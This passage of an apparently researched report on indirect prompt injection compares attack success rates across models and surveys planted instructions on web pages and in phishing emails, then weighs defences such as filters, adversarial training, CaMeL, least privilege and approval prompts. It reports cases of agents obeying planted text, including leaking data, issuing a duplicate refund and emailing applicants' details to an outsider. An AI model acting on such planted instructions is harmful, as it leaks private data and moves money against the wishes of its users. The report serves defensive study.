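| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 stored attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 stored attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
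| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Average per attempt | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | The same | Average per attempt | 31.5% |

Each new model did much better than its predecessor on the same test, which is the most dependable finding in the table. This is good evidence that newer models better resist known kinds of planted text, but weaker evidence about new kinds, because stored attacks can't adapt when they fail. Both laboratories have also retired older injection tests that their models had nearly mastered, so a very low rate may mean only that a test has become too easy.

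Another weakness of the GPT-Red figures is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist planted instructions, so GPT-6 Astra had already trained against much the same attacker. Its 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks, most of which presumably came from people, is a better guide to how it would handle other attackers.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table's rates for Claude Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) can't be compared directly, because they come from different tests. Anthropic's test and OpenAI's both counted up to 15 attempts, but the sets of attacks differed and the settings may have too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in both, scored 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. It is fairer to compare each model with Sol. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that Opus 5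 is the more resistant of the two, because nobody ran both models on the same attacks.

The order of the models can also change from test to test. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5 (2.0%), followed by Claude Mythos 5 (2.6%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (5.9%). In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded least often against Sonnet 5 (0.93%), compared with 3.70% for Opus 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, less resistant than Sol, but they did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

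Safeguards can make more difference than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That figure must include the safeguards, because the model alone had a rate of 3.70%. It therefore applies to people who use Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds an agent on the bare model can't assume the same rate.

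Rates for a single model can differ enormously without contradicting each other, because the tests measure different things. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% per attempt in the competition and 2.5% in the rerun of attacks that had already worked on some model. Anthropic measured 8.0% in a browser test with an attacker that combined many known techniques, and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. Gray Swan's very strong attacks reached 63% with 100 attempts.

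OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated environment with a message board containing posts urging agents to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol complied in 52% of trials and Astra in none. Sol's rate in the GPT-Red test was 3.77%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to bring out this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but a company that knew only the 3.77% figure might have badly underestimated how often Sol could obey planted instructions in an unfamiliar setting.

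Tenet's 85% figure for fake Sentry reports appears to measure how often a finished attack worked, whereas the competition's rates include every failed draft. The closest equivalent in the competition is the rerun of successful attacks. This comparison is still loose, because Tenet tested coding products with their own approval settings and, as far as the published accounts show, did not require the agent to hide what it had done.

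## What attackers have been seen to do

Most of what is known about indirect prompt injection comes from people who attack systems to test them. There is plenty of evidence that people other than testers also plant instructions for AI models, but very little that an assistant has obeyed one and harmed somebody. Planting instructions meets only the first of the five conditions for a successful attack, so it isn't by itself evidence of the highest grade, which requires an attack used against a real victim.

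### Planted instructions on the open web

The largest count comes from public web pages, which researchers can search without permission. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of Censys and a similar service, Shodan, raised the total to 15,387.

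Very few of these instructions tried to steal anything. An instruction can count under more than one aim in the table.

| Aim of the planted text | Instances | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal that it is one | 3,096 | 245 |
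| Replace the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the AI's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The most common wording, which appeared 3,504 times, was an instruction to return random numbers. Of the 13 attempts to obtain information, nine were aimed at the model's hidden instructions and four at secrets. Another 157 instructions contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. Website operators had placed about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and many seem to have wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their text.

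To test how often such text works, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different planted instructions, in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models followed them in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Two commercial models of undisclosed size followed them in 5 of 800 runs.

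We can't multiply 1.6% by 15,387 to estimate how many of the instructions would work, because the test used each wording once, while 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. When the models received a page's full code, about a fifth of the runs ended in an error because the page was too long for some of them, so some of the apparent resistance was only a failure to process the page. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have generally done better in their makers' tests. None of the models had tools, so a successful instruction could only spoil a summary.

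The search method is a bigger problem. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. Pasquini and colleagues found that plausible false diagnoses worked far better than such phrases on operations agents, and a search of this kind would probably miss an attacker who used a false diagnosis. It could also miss the disguised and changing instructions that Khodayari and colleagues say are described in *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The count is therefore a minimum, and it is likely to be least complete for the most skilful attackers.

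Google published a similar study in April 2026. It searched several editions of Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business and traps for AI crawlers, one of which led to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data. Others contained commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. It did not find a significant number of attacks that used the data theft methods security researchers had published in 2025.

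Google also reported that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl editions vary between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, shows ten instructions planted on live websites. One gave an agent complete directions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, a second directed donations to a payment link, and a third contained a command to delete files. An agent that could make payments or run commands might do real damage if it obeyed any of these.

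Some other examples look much less like crime. One page contained a request for a secret API key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle. Another site had an instruction to write a poem about corn. The most elaborate instruction was labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody inspects the page, but it may have been a joke. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", although the post doesn't show any agent paying, deleting or disclosing anything.

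### What carries over to tickets and alerts

Web pages differ from operational text in that the person writing one usually can't know which assistants will visit it. Someone who files a support ticket knows which company will receive it, and may be able to guess what that company's agent can do.

The injected text also comes from different people. A website's operator can write anything on their own pages, but the attacker in a ticket or email is an outsider writing into somebody else's system. The closest equivalent in the web study is text that visitors left in comments and forums, which accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 instructions from Common Crawl. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages that require a login, and Khodayari and colleagues note that customer-support agents often work on such pages. The rarity of data theft on the open web is therefore weak evidence that it is rare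 in ticket systems.

The methods of hiding text carry over better to email, which can use the same code as web pages. About 87% of the instructions in the web study were invisible to an ordinary visitor, for example because the text was in a comment in the page's code or had the same colour as the background. Planted text also tends to stay in place. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. An injection in an old ticket could remain in a company's archive just as long before the company connects an agent to it.

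### Phishing emails written for two readers

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that address both employees and their AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the sample looked like internal correspondence. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its origin. For the employee, it included a password-protected attachment and the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software.

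The email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. An employee who ignored the email might still read the assistant's summary of the inbox. The instruction could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in that summary, and so persuade the employee to open it. Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee who made the change would then pay the attacker.

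This is better evidence about operational text than the web studies provide, because somebody put the instruction in a real phishing email. But Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and finding such an email doesn't show that it deceived an assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports only what the hidden instruction could do. TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI* nevertheless said Barracuda had found that these messages deceive AI assistants.

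It is plausible that hidden instructions in phishing emails sometimes work. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text took control of an email summariser, but that summariser had no protection, and commercial assistants usually have some. Criminals' use of hidden instructions is also weak evidence that they work, because adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort and would be worth trying even if it worked only very rarely.

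In August 2025, before Barracuda's report, *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) described similar emails, which falsely warned of expiring passwords and carried hidden text possibly meant for automated security analysis. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* covers Sublime Security's research on text meant to make AI mail filters classify a malicious email as safe. Such a filter only decides what to do with a message, so misleading it helps the phishing email arrive but doesn't give the attacker an agent's access to files or tools.

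Attackers have also hidden prompt injections in the plain-text version of emails, according to Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint. Many emails contain both a formatted and a plain-text version, and the reader normally sees only the formatted one. Rapp told IEEE Spectrum that in recent attacks the plain-text version was completely different and contained a prompt injection, which an AI system could pick up and "possibly" act on. The magazine calls the strategy effective, which is a stronger claim than Rapp's.

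### Criminal tools and known victims

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. If true, this would be a change from February, when Google saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods on the web. Ready-made tools would let people with little skill attempt these attacks. However, this is a press report, which is weaker evidence than a technical analysis of a tool. Even a finished tool that is on sale might not work, because criminals also defraud their customers.

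In May 2026, the security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far. The unauthorised Cline release is the best-documented case, though its link to the planted issue title is unproven. Nobody has shown that the macOS.Gaslight malware misled an AI analyst.

Darktrace sells protection against email attacks, so it had no commercial reason to understate the number. But "attested" victims are only those that somebody discovered and reported, so the true number could be much higher.

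### Easier methods

The list may be short because criminals can get what they want more easily in other ways. Google says this was true in the past because attackers weigh effort against reward, they found indirect prompt injection exotic and difficult, and the AI systems they took over often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their own work.

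Attackers can succeed without prompt injection. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, Australia's cyber security agency lists phishing and business email compromise among the most common threats to small businesses. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an account, such as a supplier's, and asks for a payment. This needs only an employee who believes the email, whereas prompt injection needs an assistant that reads the text, follows its instructions and has the right permissions.

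A criminal who wants to use a company's AI assistant can also steal an employee's login and ask the assistant for help. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test of this using Copilot. Starting from one employee's account, the testers took over the chief executive's account and arranged a fraudulent transfer of $250,000. The assistant helped them find sensitive information and write convincing messages. It treated them as the employee, so they didn't need to trick it.

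Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models in their own operations. They may find it more useful to run a model themselves than to inject prompts into someone else's.

### Attacks that look like authorised work

The other explanation is that successful attacks happen but nobody recognises them. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, it uses a valid account and tools the company gave it. The company's records may therefore look normal, as in the Supabase demonstration and two of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot.

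An investigator may also find the harm without finding its cause. If Barracuda's hidden instruction worked, the targeted company would discover that an employee had opened a malicious attachment and would probably record an ordinary phishing attack. The assistant's misleading summary might appear nowhere in the investigation. A summary that left out an important email would be even harder to trace, because it would look as if someone had overlooked the email.

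The Cline case shows that discovering and documenting an attack can depend heavily on luck. The attack was discovered because somebody published an unauthorised release that anyone could see. The planted title survived only in a public archive of GitHub activity, and a company's private ticket system has no such archive.

Yet victims discover many crimes later. A thief who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, and stolen money will be missing from the accounts. If such crimes were widespread, many companies would be looking for an explanation, and some would probably trace the theft to an agent. Spies, however, have good reason to hide what they have taken.

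Attackers prefer easier methods, which probably explains most of the fraud and extortion missing from the documented cases. Part of the evidence is text planted on the open web, which is visible whether or not it works and rarely tries to steal. But that evidence doesn't come from tickets, alerts or messages, and the searches behind it favour crude attacks. There is no good reason to think that the known cases of quiet information theft and misleading summaries are close to the real number.

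### Records that could settle the question

Another possible explanation is that criminals often try but the models or other safeguards stop them. Telling the explanations apart would require counting attempts as well as successes.

| What a search of many companies' records finds | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Few planted instructions in tickets and email | Attackers mostly use other methods |
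| Many planted instructions, but no actions that follow them | Models or other safeguards stop the attacks |
| Many planted instructions, followed by actions that no employee requested | Attacks succeed without being noticed |

To count attempts, companies would need to keep each message exactly as it arrived, including the hidden parts, both versions of an email and anything the sender later edited or deleted. Email security companies are well placed to count them because they see incoming messages whether or not an assistant obeys them. The number missing from Barracuda's report would therefore be very useful, especially if Barracuda published it every few months with the number of emails examined.

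To count successful attacks, a company needs a record of what its agent did and what it had read before acting. A database log typically shows that the agent's account ran a query, but not that a stranger's ticket was in the model's input at the time. A more useful record would include the employee's request, each piece of outside text with its source, every tool call with its inputs and results, and any approval a person gave. The software around the model has to keep this record, because a model that follows a planted instruction may also follow an order not to mention that instruction.

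An investigator could look for tool calls containing a detail that first appeared in an outsider's text, such as a web address, a table name or a command. Many of these calls would be harmless, since an agent that answers a ticket has to use the customer's account number. A call that sent one customer's data to a web address from another customer's ticket would be much more suspicious.

This method would miss some attacks. An agent that wrongly calls an alert harmless may make no tool call, so somebody would have to compare its answer with the original alert. For an assistant such as Copilot, much of the necessary information is on Microsoft's servers, and customers would depend on the company to keep it and let them see it. The records would also contain private messages and perhaps passwords, so companies have a good reason to delete them early, which makes old attacks harder to find.

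## Which controls stop an obeyed instruction from doing damage

Some controls make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Others limit the damage when it does obey, by restricting what it can do or where it can send data. The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying, because a model that usually resists may still obey once, but it can't take an action it has no permission to take.

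### Filters that discard the data with the attack

A filter checks each email, document or query result for planted instructions before the agent's model reads it, and often discards the whole item if it finds any. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters and other defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as handling email and payments.

One attack imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it succeeded in 46.19% of attempts with no defence and 0.24% with a filter called PromptGuard. But the filter also removed information the agent needed, so during the attack the agent finished only 16.19% of its real tasks, compared with 31.90% without the filter.

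A company could easily miss this drawback, because the same agent did slightly better with PromptGuard than without it when nobody was attacking. An attacker who can't steal anything might still use the filter to stop an assistant from working. If the software fetches twenty tickets as one result, a single ticket that sets off the filter could hide the other nineteen.

PromptGuard was also much weaker against two other attacks, which succeeded in 20.00% and 31.19% of attempts, only about a quarter less often than with no filter. Another filter, PIGuard, reduced the average success rate of five ready-made attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Under attack, the agent finished 33.8% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% with no defense.

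### When more training attacks gave less protection

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection. They run an automated attacker against the model, keep the planted texts that work, and retrain the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. He et al. tested whether training on a larger set of successful attacks makes a model more resistant.

Researchers ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes these as hard cases because simple attacks had worked on all 40 when the model had no protection.

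The model trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model copies recorded correct actions.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
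|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward for good results | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward for good results | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee more resistance, but weak evidence that it usually reduces resistance. For Qwen3-4B, the training method made a larger difference than the choice of collection. Training the model to copy correct actions gave the lower hijacking rates but cut the share of ordinary tasks it finished from 61.86% to about 50%.

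He and colleagues blame the attack tools' lack of variety, at least in part. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick in new words. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they judge it by comparing wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met this test by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks can therefore learn to resist only a few tricks.

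The PIPETTE training method rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Its developers tested three models trained this way against attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times per task. The attacks succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, depending on the model and the attack. The highest rate was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, where the same attack succeeded on 37 tasks before training and four afterwards. The models finished about as many ordinary tasks as before training.

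That is a large improvement, but four open tasks are still enough for a persistent attacker. The attackers also used a small model to write their text, and He and colleagues say a bigger effort may succeed more often.

### Permissions that hold when the model obeys

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The narrower database role and the read-only mode from the Supabase case are examples.

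Least privilege can't stop an attack that misuses a permission the agent needs. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The document with the real account number also contains a planted instruction to pay a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a system that checks only permissions would allow both.

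*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from tests of Claude Code and Codex. A refund agent was supposed to leave one order alone because the customer had already received the money. Planted text claimed that the earlier refund had never arrived. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, refunded another $3,612.59, and finished its report as usual.

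Limiting which refunds the assistant could issue would have worked better than simply allowing or forbidding all refunds. For example, the payment software could refuse to refund any order twice without a person's approval. Customers whose first refund really had failed would then wait longer, but a planted story could not change the rule. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), likewise points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

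### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, the design that Supabase recommended, in 2025. It keeps strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose an employee asks an agent to collect the invoice numbers from today's tickets and send them to the billing department. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no tickets. It writes a short program that fetches the tickets, finds the invoice numbers and emails them to billing.
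2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs an invoice number, a second model reads the ticket and returns the number. This model has no tools.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the values against rules, for example that customer data must not leave the company.

If a ticket contains an instruction to query the customer database, the instruction reaches only the reading model, which can't run the query, and the program has no step that runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, explains that the attack can still affect the value the reading model returns. A ticket could therefore supply a false invoice number, and only the rules in the last step could prevent harm.

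CaMeL's main drawback is that the planning model has to write the whole program before the tickets are read. This works well for the invoice request but poorly for "read each ticket and do whatever the customer needs", because the right action depends on the ticket.

The loss in task performance varies a great deal between tests. In He and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%, and the agent finished 56 of 97 ordinary tasks instead of 60. A review, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), also describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

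*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured a much larger drop in task completion when one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The two strongest models had little to gain, since attacks on them succeeded 0% and 1.5% of the time without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might do better against GPT-5.5 than the ones they used.

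Every attack that still succeeded used the handover between agents. In one demonstration, where all three agents used CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent put the resulting text into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. ServiceNow's agents had a similar weakness when one passed a ticket's instructions to another.

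Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send instructions and outside data to each other separately. After this change, no attack succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Later designs try to avoid CaMeL's rigid plans by judging each action when the agent proposes it. In Liang and colleagues' system, SIEVE, ordinary code approves any tool call one would expect from the user's request. A language model judges the rest and may ask the user. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 0.34% of attacks succeeded, and the agent finished 87.63% of ordinary tasks. However, a simulator answered the questions meant for the user, and real users may answer less carefully.

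Liu and colleagues' checker relies on a language model for every judgement. It blocked 86% of the harmful actions in their recorded attacks and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 legitimate actions a day would have three or four of them blocked. Such a checker makes damage rarer but doesn't rule it out, whereas an agent can't take an action it lacks permission for.

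### Blocking the way out

A sandbox can stop an agent from opening files it doesn't need or contacting unfamiliar addresses. Even if a planted instruction made the agent run a program designed to steal keys, the program couldn't read the keys or send them to the attacker.

How well a network block works depends on which destinations the agent may still contact. In the Copilot leaks, the data left through services that Microsoft had approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A network block also doesn't prevent harm done through systems the agent is allowed to use, such as a wrong refund.

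### The Rule of Two, tried on a ticket agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these restrictions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only with a person approving its actions or with some other reliable check. Willison's lethal trifecta partly inspired the rule, but C also covers changes such as deleting a record.

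Ticket 14 asked for the largest customers' contact details. The support assistant that processed it had all three properties: it read customers' tickets, could query the whole customer database and sent replies. The table shows what would happen under different permissions if the model obeyed the request.

| Permissions | Result if the model obeys | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, as above | The attacker receives the contact details | Nothing |
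| A and B: an employee has to send every reply | The details appear in a draft and leak only if the employee sends it | Automatic replies |
| A and C: no customer database, and a new session for each ticket | The agent has no contact details to send | Answers about a customer's own account |
| B and C: the agent reads only tickets from employees | The agent never sees ticket 14 | Help for customers |
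| A, B and C, but the agent can read only the record of the customer who filed the ticket | The database rejects the query | Answers that need other customers' records |

The design with A and C needs a new session for each ticket because tickets are private data too. An agent that read several tickets in one session could put one customer's complaint in its reply to another customer, even without access to the database.

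The last design still has all three properties, so a strict reading of the rule would require a person to supervise it. But it is probably the best of the five for many support teams, because an attacker can get only their own record. That limit holds only if ordinary software selects the record using the customer's login and nothing in the ticket. Meta's rule helps designers notice a dangerous combination, but it doesn't distinguish between access to one record and access to all of them. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

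The rule also doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection. For example, the agent with A and C could still give a customer false information in a reply.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

The design with A and B works only if the employee reads the drafts. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm warnings, and evidence from coding agents suggests this happens often.

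Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That doesn't prove carelessness, because, as Anthropic notes, most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. In a more informative test, which used commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

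Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. This may be right, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Someone can check every line of code and still miss a command that copied a password, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

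Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

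Many approval prompts tell people little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear, for example because it showed a short command that ran a longer script. These mishaps were not necessarily attacks, but a planted instruction could exploit the same weak review. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people may keep approving actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not because they trust the agent more.

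Companies can reserve requests for user approval for actions that matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox has the right limits.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users, so that a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and let 116 through. The gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss just because Anthropic used these results to justify its own product decision.

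Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported defeating auto mode, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Rehberger advises people who run coding agents unattended to use a sandbox, restrict its outgoing connections and keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe choice for an agent that an attacker might target.
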